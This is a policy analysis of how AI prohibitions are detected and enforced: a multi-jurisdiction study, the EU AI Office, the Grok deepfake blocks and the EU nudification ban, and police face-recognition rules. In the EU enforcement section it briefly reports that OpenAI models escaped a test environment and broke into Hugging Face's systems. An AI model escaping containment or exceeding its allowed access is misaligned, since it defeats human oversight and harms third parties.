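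### Who would notice a breach

The study found 127 prohibitions, of which 71 (56 percent) don't specify who would notice a breach. Of the other 56 prohibitions, over half rely on the regulated party to monitor itself, and 30 percent mention monitoring without specifying who must do it. Only 14 percent identify someone else, which is about eight prohibitions, or one in sixteen of the total.

These outside monitors include Taiwan's police, a Japanese ministry buying AI systems, and a returning officer in Singapore, the official who runs an election. All already existed for other purposes, and none is an AI safety institute.

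The Dubai International Financial Centre, a free zone with its own data protection law, has regulations from 2023 that forbid certain commercial uses of AI unless the company meets stated conditions. In 2026 its data protection commissioner used existing accreditation powers to add a scheme under which accredited third parties certify compliance, instead of tightening the rule into a ban. Schwab and colleagues think several jurisdictions could improve existing laws in the same way, by adding one missing element.

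The share of prohibitions that lack a detection mechanism varies by form and target. Some of the figures below were calculated by subtraction from the published ones.

| Type of prohibition | Number | No detection mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute bans | 39 | 27 (69%) |
| All other forms, mainly conditional bans and restrictions | 88 | 44 (50%) |
| Aimed at a use | 90 | About half |
| Aimed at a capability | 24 | About three-fifths |
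| Aimed at an outcome | 13 | Most |

The gap between 69 and 50 percent amounts to only about seven provisions. Of the absolute bans, 27 lack a mechanism. If they lacked one only as often as the other provisions, the number would be about 20.

The contrast between conditional prohibitions and absolute bans may also be due in large part to the EU. About 90 percent of the EU's 29 prohibitions are conditional, which makes roughly 26, or nearly a third of the 88 conditional prohibitions. Most EU prohibitions specify a detection mechanism. If all 26 did, 71 percent of the remaining 62 would lack one, and the contrast would disappear. Schwab and colleagues release the individual provision records only on request, so the published figures aren't enough to settle this. They do support the finding that most prohibitions of any kind leave detection to the company or to chance.

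The wording of prohibitions also varies. EU and Brazilian texts mostly use "shall not." In Japan and Taiwan, prohibitions mainly require a company to take specified steps against a harm, and a company that takes them has complied even if the harm occurs. An inspector can check those steps more easily than the harm itself. Australia, India, Israel and the Emirates use "should," which creates no real duty, so some of the 127 are prohibitions only in a loose sense.

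### Bans on uses, capabilities and outcomes

There are 90 prohibitions on AI uses and 24 on capabilities. About half of the use prohibitions are in binding law, compared with a fifth of the capability prohibitions. If legislators chose their rules for ease of checking, one might expect more prohibitions on capabilities, because a tester can check for those before release.

No prohibition in the study sets a threshold at which a capability becomes unlawful. Emirati ethics guidance, for example, rules out systems that autonomously hurt or deceive people, but a tester would have to decide how much deception counts. India and New South Wales address the same worry about losing control of a system. India requires human approval of critical actions, while New South Wales limits self-replication and requires real-time kill switches, which an inspector can at least test.

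Prohibitions are also scarce where the potential harm is greatest. Only one covers help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none covers offensive cyber capabilities, although some rules on weapons may exist in the national security law that the study excluded. The economic case for prohibiting what nobody can verify is strongest for harms of that size, so a government following the normative claim would presumably have started there. Schwab and colleagues found most prohibitions in areas such as manipulation and children's safety, where criminal or online safety law already forbade the underlying conduct and legislators only had to extend it.

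Enforcing a capability ban would take technical staff, and many of these governments have begun to hire them. Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions have an AI safety institute or similar evaluation body. Of these bodies, only the EU's AI Office has legal power to act on what it finds, and even it has no stated duty to watch for breaches of a prohibition. The UK's AI Security Institute is among the most active testers, but it examines models that companies choose to submit and cannot compel a developer to change one. These governments have gained some monitoring capacity without the rest of enforcement capacity.

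Rules on testing have a similar weakness. Of 136 provisions on evaluation and verification, 90 allow the company or agency to assess itself. Six are in binding law, and two of those, one in the EU and one in South Korea, oblige the company that built a model to test it.

### Whether weak monitoring explains the bans

Absolute bans and a lack of detection provisions do occur together in these texts, as the descriptive claim implies, but Schwab and colleagues attribute the pattern to the kinds of law involved. Governments tend to put absolute prohibitions in criminal statutes or ethics charters, where breaches come to light through complaints, police work or pressure on a company's reputation. Conditional prohibitions mostly belong to administrative regimes that already have supervisors. On this account, the choice of law explains both the form of the ban and the lack of detection provisions,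 even if legislators never considered monitoring.

A law's failure to name a monitor is also weak evidence that no one is monitoring. Criminal codes don't usually specify who will notice a burglary, yet police still hear about burglaries. A ban with no appointed monitor could work against a company that advertises an undressing app but fail against someone who uses a downloaded model at home, and a coder would enter "not specified" in both cases.

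Absolute bans are not concentrated in countries with weak institutions either. In Peru, Chile, France, Germany and Singapore, all domestic prohibitions are absolute. France has the highest composite score in the study and Peru has the second lowest. All five countries have only a few prohibitions. A country that forbids one or two things, such as making sexual images of children, will probably forbid them without exceptions, whereas a long regulatory code needs exceptions to be workable. France and Germany also apply the EU's conditional rules, so their domestic bans add to a mostly conditional system.

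The study found no prohibitions in Nigeria or South Africa. That would be consistent with the lowest range of Glaeser and Shleifer's model, in which a government gains nothing by writing a rule it can't enforce. Two countries are very little evidence, though, and the composite scores measure national weight. The study did not count inspectors or budgets, or examine what legislators knew about monitoring before they chose a ban, which is the evidence most needed for the descriptive claim.

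The study codes legal texts, and practice can be stricter or laxer than the texts. Japan has no binding law on general-purpose AI, but an expert told the researchers that companies there understand ministry guidance to mean "obey." The UAE central bank's guidance is formally soft law, yet a bank that ignores it risks its license. In both places the authority already has power over the companies, through purchasing or licensing, and can find out what they do through its ordinary dealings with them.

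### What the EU can enforce

The EU has more binding provisions than any other jurisdiction in the study and specifies detection for most of its prohibitions, but many of the authorities responsible for it are small, new or missing. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models. National market surveillance authorities enforce most of the rules on AI systems, including the prohibitions.

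The AI Office's main powers took effect on 2 August 2026. According to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, the Office can demand documents, obtain access to models and evaluate them, order corrective measures and impose fines. It can also ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3 percent of global turnover, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. A few dozen specialists oversee the models of every major developer that sells in Europe. Stan reports 36 people in the Office's evaluation unit, and Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, relays a later New York Times estimate of about 40 in its AI safety unit.

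The Office has so few staff that it depends on others to report breaches. 高 describes three channels the Office has opened: a complaint tool for the public, another for companies that build products on someone else's model, and a confidential one for whistleblowers. The Office's early record of detecting incidents itself is poor. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, complained that the EU learned of the incident from a company blog post. Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that the Commission has also acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report on an earlier escape in May.

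The Office's legal reach is also uncertain. The AI Act is largely product law, built around the moment a company places something on the market, and the lawyers Soares interviewed disagree about how it applies to a model still in testing. The Commission maintains that the duties apply from the start of a model's main training until its retirement.

So far, the Commission has enforced the Act mainly by asking companies for information. It sent its first formal requests soon after its enforcement powers took effect, asking how companies secure their models, whether they allow independent testing and how they monitor models after release. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November the Commission was pressing OpenAI and Anthropic for details of their safety incidents. The newsletter also describes an open letter in which civil society groups, two members of the European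 Parliament and several researchers object that the Act's most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. The signatories want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute use and test results. The Commission can now require companies to answer, but it often still cannot independently check whether the answers are true.

Most prohibitions, however, are the business of the national authorities, and member states have been slow to appoint them. The deadline was 2 August 2025. Counts since then differ because they measure different things:

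- In March 2026 the European Parliament's Members' Research Service (2026) found that the Commission's list had national contact points for 8 of the 27 member states. A copy of the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* marks three of the eight as awaiting final adoption.
- By 17 June 2026, according to a tracker by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, 9 member states had designated both kinds of authority the Act requires, 12 had done so in part or had proposals pending, and 6 had designated none. Germany, France and Spain were in the middle group.
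- On 1 September 2026, Cabas Arráiz (2026), in *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?*, listed 41 market surveillance authorities across the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Some countries have several, so this doesn't mean that most countries have one.

The June figure is the most useful because it counts countries and separates appointments from plans. Even so, an appointment may not mean much in practice. The tracker counts Denmark among the nine because of a law in force since August 2025. A year later, *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026), an article in the Danish newspaper B.T., reported that the country had not yet designated a national supervisor and that people had no way to complain. One possible explanation for the conflict is that the law names an agency that has yet to start the work.

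None of the three counts includes staff. The AI Act requires national authorities to have adequate technical, financial and human resources, but a count of agencies can't show whether any of them employs someone able to examine an AI system. On paper, the authorities can monitor remotely, inspect data sets and source code, and impose penalties.

The missing authorities matter more because the EU, like the countries with criminal bans, expects to learn about breaches from the public. The European Commission calls individual complaints "an essential contribution" to enforcement. Suppose an employee finds that her company uses software to read her emotions from her face, which the Act forbids at work except for medical or safety reasons. In a country without an authority, she has nobody to complain to under the Act, and it is hard to see how else the breach would become known.

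The timing of the EU's rules gives the descriptive claim some support. The prohibitions, including the one on live face recognition by police, began to apply in February 2025, six months before member states had to name the authorities that would enforce them. The EU has since postponed the conditions for high-risk systems, which need far more supervision, to December 2027 and August 2028. The same amendment banned tools that make sexual images of people without their consent. But according to New York Times reporting relayed by Uuk, fears about competitiveness slowed implementation, while shortages of staff and money are an obstacle to enforcement. A government that wanted to spare its companies the cost of compliance would also postpone the conditions first, since they affect many more businesses.

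There is little public sign of cases under the 2025 prohibitions, though some should have appeared by now if bans take few resources to enforce. When the AI Board, the forum of member states, met on 18 November 2026, national officials compared experiences with market surveillance and prohibited practices, but the account in Uuk's newsletter mentions no case or fine. Authorities may have acted without publicity, or companies may have dropped the forbidden practices in advance. The Commission is also to enforce the Act directly against some AI systems, but the Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* shows that the rules for this were still a draft in November 2026.

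## Sexual deepfake tools: the Grok blocks and the EU ban

The AI Act's newest prohibition covers tools that make sexual images of real people without their consent. It followed a scandal over the chatbot Grok in January 2026. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok within weeks, while European regulators opened investigations and the EU changed its law. The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026.

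### Three blocks and what ended them

Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok, which people can use inside his social network, X. xAI added an image generator with a "spicy mode" for adult content in summer 2025, according to Berry (2026), in *Malaysia, Indonesia block Grok AI bot over explicit images*. In late December, it also let users edit pictures. Users then made large numbers of sexualized deepfakes of women and girls and shared them directly on X, according to Seck and Maier (2026), in *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain*.

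The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports thousands of nude images, some of them of minors. The EESC, an EU advisory committee, points out that research on these images covers only publicly accessible material. It therefore misses what schoolboys, for instance, send each other, so any such figure is a minimum.

In early January, Malaysia's communications regulator sent X and xAI notices demanding effective safeguards. The companies replied by pointing to their tools for reporting bad images, which the regulator called insufficient to prevent harm. xAI also restricted image generation and editing to paying users, but critics thought this didn't solve the problem. Malaysia then blocked Grok as a "preventive and proportionate measure" until effective safeguards were in place (Ng and Tarigan, 2026, *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake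 scandal builds*).

Indonesia had acted a day earlier. Its communications minister called non-consensual sexual deepfakes a serious violation of human rights and dignity. Alexander Sabar, the official who supervises the country's digital space, said initial findings showed that Grok had no effective safeguards against pornographic images based on photos of Indonesian residents.

The Philippines followed with a technical assessment by several agencies. ContentAsia's *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block* (2026) quotes a part of it that refers to Grok's past association with such images and to the action Indonesia and Malaysia had already taken. This resembles the way US states copy each other's laws with little effort, as Mulligan and Shleifer describe.

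| Country | Block began | Block ended | What came before the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 10 January | 1 February | A letter from X describing its measures against misuse |
| Malaysia | 11 January | By 25 January | A meeting with X on 21 January, then "confirmation" of new safeguards |
| Philippines | 16 January | 21 January | An explanation from X and an official check |

All three governments accepted assurances from the company, and none of their announcements, as reported, includes test results such as the share of undressing requests the new filters refused. The Philippines came closest to a published check. Renato Paraiso, of its cybercrime center, said officials had checked xAI's safeguards and were satisfied, but the reported statement doesn't describe the method. Malaysia's regulator didn't say who had confirmed the new safeguards. Indonesia relied on the letter and promised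 to keep watching for further violations, according to Bloomberg's *Indonesia permits Elon Musk’s Grok to resume service after ban* (2026).

A regulator with an account and a consenting colleague's photo could have tested in an afternoon whether Grok still undressed people, and repeated the test after each update. Regulators could also have searched X for new images. But without X's records, they couldn't have seen the images that users kept private or counted the requests that the filters missed.

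The blocks fit the descriptive claim in one respect, because Malaysia's came after a softer demand had failed and all three ended once the company offered safeguards. But these regulators had little trouble noticing the abuse, much of which happened in public. They seem to have lacked a quick way to make a foreign company act on a notice, which is a weakness in enforcement rather than monitoring capacity. Ofcom, the UK media regulator, instead opened an investigation that could end in a fine of up to 10 percent of X's qualifying global revenue or a court order blocking the site. A regulator that can impose fines that large has less need to start with a block.

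Attitudes to pornography may also have contributed to the blocks. Malaysia's regulator objected to "obscene" and "indecent" images as well as non-consensual ones, so even a perfect consent check wouldn't have satisfied it. The blocks, which lasted between 5 and 22 days, also stopped people from using Grok for lawful purposes.

### From images to tools

The European Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the AI Act didn't include a ban on undressing tools. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, added one in March 2026, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas's summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Parliament approved the package in June by 423 votes to 57 (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). The timing suggests the Grok scandal was the main cause, and Belgium's digital minister backed the measure as the "Grok amendment."

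Politicians nevertheless gave monitoring as one of their reasons for the ban. Michael McNamara, who helped lead Parliament's work on the law, complained that victims had been able to seek a remedy only if they discovered an image, and said the ban would stop the images at source (quoted in Kitson 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*).

In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) also criticise the older EU rules for depending on victims to find and report images. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 46 women and four men to deepfake pornography. These 50 cases include leftover search results and pages that may never have held a picture. Manipulated images of eight members, all women, were still online, and 22 members appeared on pages that put a link to an undressing tool beside their biography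 or portrait. A regulator can find a popular tool once, while a victim relying on the older rules would have to keep repeating such a search to protect herself.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) therefore adds two prohibitions to Article 5 of the AI Act. Point (ba) forbids anyone to market, put into service or use an AI system that makes or alters realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without that person's "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent." Point (bb) covers child sexual abuse material and has no exception for consent.

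Taken alone, these points might outlaw almost any capable image generator, since somebody could probably get it to make such a picture. A further paragraph, 1a, narrows them. A provider breaks the rule if the forbidden material is the system's intended purpose. Otherwise, it breaks the rule only if two things are true:

- The system's design or capabilities make such material a foreseeable and reproducible outcome, without significant technical modification.
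- The system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent this reliably and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

Users break the rule only if they use a system for the purpose of making the material. The fashion retailer's dress pictures therefore stay legal even if the provider has neglected its safeguards. The recitals, which explain the law's aims, also exclude partly nude pictures that reveal no intimate parts, so some of the January pictures of women in bikinis would presumably fall outside the ban.

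For a general image tool, then, the ban works as a conditional permission. According to Kitson, providers may not put a system on the EU market unless it has adequate technical safeguards. Whether a company may sell its generator therefore depends on how well the company itself prevents and detects abuse. The table lists what an enforcer must establish when the pictures show adults.

| Who | What makes the conduct unlawful | What an enforcer has to establish |
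|---|---|---|
| Provider of a tool built to undress people | It makes the pictures without consent | The tool's purpose, and whether its consent check works |
| Provider of a general image tool | Foreseeable output and inadequate safeguards | How often the safeguards fail, and what better ones would achieve |
| Person using either tool | Aiming to make such a picture without consent | The user's purpose, and what the person pictured agreed to |

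Even a tool built for undressing isn't subject to an absolute ban, because it can operate lawfully with consent. According to recital 12, its provider should distribute it in a way that allows consent to be reliably collected and demonstrated. An enforcer can find the tool's site with a web search, but must then show that its consent check is inadequate. This takes more work than enforcing a ban on all undressing tools, but it allows consenting adults to keep using them.

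The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is whichever is lower (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A company with a turnover of €10 billion could owe up to €700 million, while a small site with a turnover of €1 million could owe at most €70,000. For the small site, losing its web address or payment service would probably be worse than the fine.

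### How good the safeguards must be

Recital 12 of the European Union regulation gives examples of safeguards a provider can use, including removing harmful pictures from the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, restricting certain uses, watching for abuse, and letting people report images. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the forbidden material. A company that keeps control of its tool, for example by offering it through a website, may also have to track and report misuse, within the limits of privacy law.

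Critics can fairly object that this standard is vague. Suppose a popular tool gets a million requests a month to undress someone in a picture, and its filter stops 99.9 percent of them. A thousand pictures would still get through. That seems to fail the article, which requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" such pictures, but it might satisfy the recital, which accepts a sufficient reduction.

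With 7 percent of turnover at stake, a cautious company may refuse to generate swimwear, medical pictures and art, while a careless one may argue that everybody else uses the same filter. In April 2026, before the text was final, *Addition to the AI Act* (Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann, 2026), a policy brief from the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, welcomed the planned ban but called for careful drafting so that it wouldn't catch legitimate uses.

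In Recital 14, the legislators reply that the prohibitions are "closely tailored." For adults, they cover only realistic pictures of identifiable people made without their consent. Providers of general tools need only take reasonable and adequate measures. There is also a practical case for flexible wording, since a fixed list of filters would soon be out of date and a fixed pass rate would encourage companies to prepare for the test and neglect everything else.

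This answers the complaint that the ban goes too far better than it answers the complaint that nobody can tell what the ban requires. The Commission could remove much of the uncertainty by specifying test methods and acceptable failure rates in its guidelines. It published draft guidelines on the day the ban began and will take comments until 8 January 2027, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. Companies will spend at least the first five weeks of the ban without final guidance.

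The duty to correct "observed or reported" misuse also gives companies a reason not to look for misuse, since they will then observe less of it. Figueroa and colleagues describe a similar incentive for firms not to investigate their own products. The regulation partly addresses this by listing abuse detection among the possible safeguards, so an enforcer could treat a lack of detection as a failing in itself.

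### Testing without breaking the law

Anyone who wants to check these safeguards soon runs into legal and ethical limits. Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, reports a test of ten undressing sites for the publication Indicator, carried out with the think tank Agora Digitale Transformation. The testers uploaded a realistic AI-generated picture of a person who doesn't exist, because they didn't want to use a real person's photo without consent. No site rejected the picture for its content. Eight began undressing it without payment, and six delivered a nude result for free. (A press release from Austria's Greens, Grüne (2026), gives five.)

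The testers may not have observed any breach, because the ban protects identifiable real people. The result is still strong evidence that the sites don't check consent. According to Grüne, nine of the ten mention it only in their terms of use, usually with a tick-box. A tick-box can't establish whether the person in a photo agreed, or whether that person exists. Mantzarlis concludes that regulators will need either full visibility into how the sites process photos or a legal safe harbor for tests with real photos donated for the purpose.

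Testing for child sexual abuse material is harder still, because a tester who gets a model to produce it may commit a serious crime. A responsible company might therefore be unable to confirm that its safeguards work. Point (bb) makes an exception where national law provides a "without right" defense, meaning that the person had a lawful reason to make the material. Recital 13 applies this exception to legitimate evaluation and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system's safeguards fail) of a system's compliance. Because the exception depends on national law, a tester's protection may differ between member states.

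The UK government proposed a more direct solution in November 2025, through an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill. The amendment would let ministers authorize AI developers and child-protection organizations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test whether models can produce such images. The government argued that existing criminal law stopped developers from testing, so people could act only after the images were circulating.

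In Glaeser and Shleifer's terms, a testing defense lowers the finding cost. A check that used to carry a risk of prosecution would require only the testers' time and some secure equipment, and a regulator could make permission depend on passing it. But the tests would do little about a site that exists for abuse, because its owners are unlikely to invite testers in.

### Who enforces the ban

Which regulator is responsible for a tool depends on how the company built it and where it runs. The Commission's AI Office supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and systems inside the largest online platforms. Grok on X appears to fit both descriptions. National authorities supervise small undressing sites that run on somebody else's model. At least two of the sites in Indicator's test send photos to a model they label as Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese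 company Alibaba.

In late November, 81 members of the European Parliament raised concerns that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework to enforce the ban, according to The Brussels Times. Belgium's minister replied that the country needed more legal preparation because it had chosen to divide the work among several authorities, and that money was available for the telecommunications regulator expected to play the central role. The Belgian parliament still had to pass the necessary law, and no date had been set for the vote.

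This minister had supported the ban in negotiations with other governments. Belgium could therefore back a ban before having anyone to enforce it, which fits the view that bans take less preparation to adopt than permits. Belgium's support also fits Iglesias Keller and Appelman's point that governments use bans to communicate authority.

On the first day of the EU ban, nine of the ten most visited undressing sites were still online, and the only one that appeared to be gone was governed by Estonian law, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The ten sites had received about 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. Lena Schilling, an Austrian Green member of the European Parliament and a target of deepfakes, compared the unenforced ban to "a speed limit without speed cameras."

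One day is too short to judge enforcement, and the comparison is only partly right. Journalists and a think tank found the sites on the first morning at no cost to any regulator, much as the economic model predicts for a ban. Getting an authority to act on what they found was harder. Victims who know which tool someone used can also complain to the authorities or enforce the ban directly in court.

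Regulators may have more success acting through the companies that the sites depend on. Grüne reports that all ten sites use the internet services company Cloudflare, eight let users log in with a Google account, and at least five accept payment through services such as Visa, Mastercard or PayPal. These companies have addresses and legal departments, and a payment company may know who owns a site when a regulator doesn't. Shultz and colleagues want the EU to require app stores, payment providers, hosts and domain registrars to check whom they serve.

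The Commission started with distribution, using another law, the Digital Services Act, on the first day of the ban to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how undressing apps might reach people through their services and what they had done to prevent it. The answers could reveal a lot about the market for these tools. But when an AI system is part of a large platform, as Grok is, recital 32 requires the company's agreement before regulators can use information gathered under one of the two laws to enforce the other. Without X's agreement, investigators who had already gathered useful evidence about Grok under the Digital Services Act might have to obtain it again for a case under the AI Act.

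## Police face recognition: bans, reversals and reporting duties

Face recognition software compares a face in an image with a database of faces and returns possible matches. Police mostly use it after a crime, to identify someone in a still photo. They can also connect it to live cameras to check everyone who walks past against a watch list. An officer can run a search without telling anyone, and the person searched for may never hear of it, so outsiders have more trouble noticing a breach of the rules than they do with an undressing website, which has to advertise.

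San Francisco, New Orleans and Virginia all banned police from using face recognition software and later changed the rule. This allows a rough before-and-after comparison, though three places are too few to support strong conclusions.

| Place | Ban | Later changes |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | May 2019, for almost all city departments | An amendment lets departments acquire and keep the technology under certain conditions |
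| New Orleans | December 2020, for the whole city government | Since summer 2022, police may search for suspects in violent crimes and must report to the council |
| Virginia | 2021, for local and campus police | A 2022 act permitted 14 uses, with an accuracy standard and annual reports, and expired in July 2026 |

### What the bans were for

San Francisco's supervisors voted eight to one to pass the first ban by a US city on police use of face recognition. According to the ordinance, the technology would worsen racial injustice, and its danger to civil rights "substantially outweighs its purported benefits" (quoted in MeriTalk).

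The rest of the ordinance was a response to a lack of oversight. *“Stop Secret Surveillance Ordinance” & Facial Recognition Ban*, a fact sheet from the sponsor, Peskin, describes rules for every surveillance technology the city uses, including public approval, a written use policy, audits and reports. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors also provided for an annual audit of whether departments follow those policies. The same supervisors, with the same auditor, allowed other surveillance tools on conditions and banned only face recognition. Weak monitoring could explain that difference only if they thought face searches were harder to audit, but the reason they gave for the ban was about harm.

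According to *San Francisco Bans Facial-Recognition Tools for Its Police and Other City Departments* (Mehrotra, 2019), the false arrest of a driver, Denise Green, led San Francisco to re-examine its policy. A license plate reader had misidentified her car as stolen, but plate readers stayed legal under the new conditions.

New Orleans fits the descriptive claim much better. In November 2020 a local news site reported that city police had been getting face searches from the FBI and the Louisiana State Police, after years of official denials. The council passed its ban a month later, by six votes to one. The Lens' *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition, predictive policing* quotes the sponsor, Jason Williams, complaining that because the council had set no limits, "there are no checks." The police chief said he hadn't known his officers had access, and asked for time to write a policy.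 Williams and another member, Helena Moreno, replied that the city should ban the technology until it had a comprehensive policy or the software became more reliable and less biased.

The ordinance as first drafted would have set up approval procedures, oversight and regular reports for the city's whole surveillance system. The council cut those parts over the year and kept outright bans on four technologies. This too is roughly what Glaeser and Shleifer's model predicts for a government that lacks the staff to enforce a more fine-grained rule, although opposition from the police or the mayor could have had the same effect.

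Virginia's 2021 law barred local and campus police from buying or deploying face recognition unless a statute expressly allowed it. Any such statute had to keep the system under the department's exclusive control and make the data accessible only with a warrant (Data Privacy + Security Insider, *Virginia Law Bans Local Police Use of Facial Recognition Technology*, 2021). Legislators seem to have been withholding permission until someone wrote conditions for the technology's use. The law did not cover the State Police, although their searches would have been no easier to check.

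### Why New Orleans and Virginia lifted them

If governments permit an AI use once they can monitor it, a workable check should have come before New Orleans lifted its ban on police face recognition, but what changed there was the level of crime. The council voted four to two in July 2022 to let police use the software again, when violent crime had reached levels unseen since Hurricane Katrina, according to SDM's *New Orleans Approves Facial Recognition After Banning the Software in 2020*. A coalition that included the privacy group EPIC (2022) had urged the council to keep the ban, arguing that these surveillance tools had shown no effect on crime and that the police had hidden their use of one of them for years.

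The council added the checks afterwards but gave up the strongest one. It had the legal power to require a judge or magistrate to approve each request, and a follow-up ordinance in August would have done so. Criminal court judges objected that they needed to understand the technology better first, so the council dropped the requirement and only urged the court to receive information about individual cases (The Lens' *Council passes ‘guardrails’ ordinance on police use of facial recognition* (2022)). A companion ordinance required criminal justice agencies to send the council raw data every month.

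Supporters of Virginia's reversal mainly cited convenience and safeguards. According to Insurance Journal's *Virginia Lawmakers Approve Relaxing Ban on Facial Recognition Technology* (2022), one legislator, Davis, said the software would spare officers from looking through hundreds of photos, and another, Surovell, pointed out that police would still need other evidence before seeking a warrant. Biometric Update's *Virginia facial recognition ban a signature away from being banned* reports that members of both parties regarded the 2021 law as temporary.

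The accuracy test in the new act wasn't a new idea either. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal laboratory, was already testing face recognition algorithms when Virginia passed its ban. The conditions may have made permission easier to vote for, but Virginia could check no more than it could have a year earlier.

San Francisco made a smaller change. Its Board of Supervisors allowed departments to acquire the technology under certain conditions. It also barred legal relief for violations that the city corrects promptly after being told of them, so a resident who reports a violation can lose the case by doing so. In the economic model, this lowers the private enforcer's gain A.

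### What Virginia's reports revealed

Virginia wrote the most detailed conditions of the three. A police department could use face recognition only for listed purposes, such as identifying a suspect, a missing person or a body. It couldn't use the technology to track a known person live in public. An operator who searched for an unlisted purpose committed a misdemeanor and lost the job after a second violation (Code of Virginia's *Facial recognition technology; approval; penalty*).

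The software also had to find the right person at least 98 percent of the time in a relevant NIST test, with minimal differences between demographic groups. That standard is less protective than it sounds because it only covers searches where the culprit is in the database. If police search 100 photos and the culprit is in the database for only 50, software that meets the standard finds 49 of those 50. In the other 50 searches, every candidate the software offers is innocent. Other rules addressed that danger by requiring a second examiner to confirm a match and barring police from citing a match to obtain a warrant. The ban on citing matches also means that judges see less of how often police rely on them.

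NIST's test verifies an algorithm, but someone also has to confirm that the police are using the algorithm that passed. The Virginia Department of General Services (2025) told departments to confirm this with the vendor. The State Police's supplier updated its algorithms automatically during routine maintenance, so the version in use could change without anyone at the department choosing it.

The record-keeping rules were better designed. Virginia State Police and Department of Criminal Justice Services' *Facial Recognition Technology Guide for Agency Reporting Requirements* (2023) called for one record per person searched per day, with the case number, the legal purpose, the type of database, the person's race and gender, and whether the search produced a lead. An officer who couldn't name a legal purpose had to record the search as unauthorized. The guide provided for audits of test searches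 because officers might have hidden searches by labeling them as tests. An agency that ran a search for another had to name the requesting agency.

No Virginia police department reported any use of face recognition for 2023 or 2024. *Use of Facial Recognition Technology by Virginia Law Enforcement Agencies* (Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services, 2025) describes a later survey of 199 local and campus departments. Of the 154 that gave usable answers, 151 said they hadn't used it and three said they had. Two of the three hadn't reported their use because of ongoing investigations, as the law allowed, and the third didn't know it had to report.

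The public reports had therefore missed every user the survey found. The exemption covers details of an investigation, but used this way it concealed that any search had happened. The survey also relied on what departments reported about themselves, and 35 didn't answer. Nobody verified the answers against the records of vendors or federal partners.

Even so, low use is plausible. Among the 132 departments that hadn't considered the technology, 67 mentioned a lack of money and 57 had never thought of it. Only eight cited the state's policy or reporting rules, so there is little sign that heavy conditions effectively banned its use. One department said it had access through partner agencies if it ever needed it.

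Legislators had asked for recommendations by November 2025 on training, data storage and accuracy across demographic groups. The department made none because it had no data. The permission lapsed on 1 July 2026, as the Virginia Commonwealth's Attorneys' Services Council had warned police in its *2026 Legislative Update* (2026). The 2021 wording is back in the code for campus police, and it should also apply to local police because the whole 2022 act expired. Legislators had set the expiry date four years earlier, so the lapse is little evidence of how they judged the reports.

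The expiry appears to have moved the State Police from conditional permission to no specific rule. The 2021 ban never applied to them, and the section containing their accuracy standard, ban on live tracking and duty to report came entirely from the 2022 act (Code of Virginia's *Facial recognition technology; authorized uses*). The change may not matter yet, because they gave up their software in March 2024, and Virginia State Police's *Facial Recognition Technology Annual Report 2025* (2026) reports zero searches.

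### The alerts missing from New Orleans's reports

Under the 2022 rules, a New Orleans detective who wants a face search sends a still image to a state center in Baton Rouge. Examiners there run the software and return a match only if at least two of them agree. The police then report the search to the council.

Ng (2023), in *‘Wholly ineffective and pretty obviously racist’*, analyzed city records for Politico and found that most searches failed to identify a suspect and that police used them disproportionately against Black people. By spring 2025, the records given to the council showed that searches had helped bring about one arrest since October 2022. The council could learn from these reports that the official searches after its reversal had probably done very little to reduce crime.

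Meanwhile, officers were using another system, run by Project NOLA, a nonprofit headed by a former police officer, Bryan Lagarde. The nonprofit had installed more than 200 face recognition cameras, many on bars and shops. From early 2023 the cameras checked passers-by against Lagarde's own watch list and sent matches to an app on officers' phones. The Washington Post's *Police secretly monitored New Orleans with facial recognition cameras* (2025) found that the alerts had played a role in dozens of arrests. None of these cases appeared in the mandatory reports to the council, and most of the police reports the newspaper obtained didn't mention face recognition either.

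Project NOLA claims at least 34 arrests, but nobody can check this because neither it nor the city keeps a public list. If the figure is roughly right, the informal system led to far more arrests than the supervised one. Investigators had complained that the official procedure was slow and often produced nothing. The informal system resembles the quick deals over construction permits that Kar and colleagues studied.

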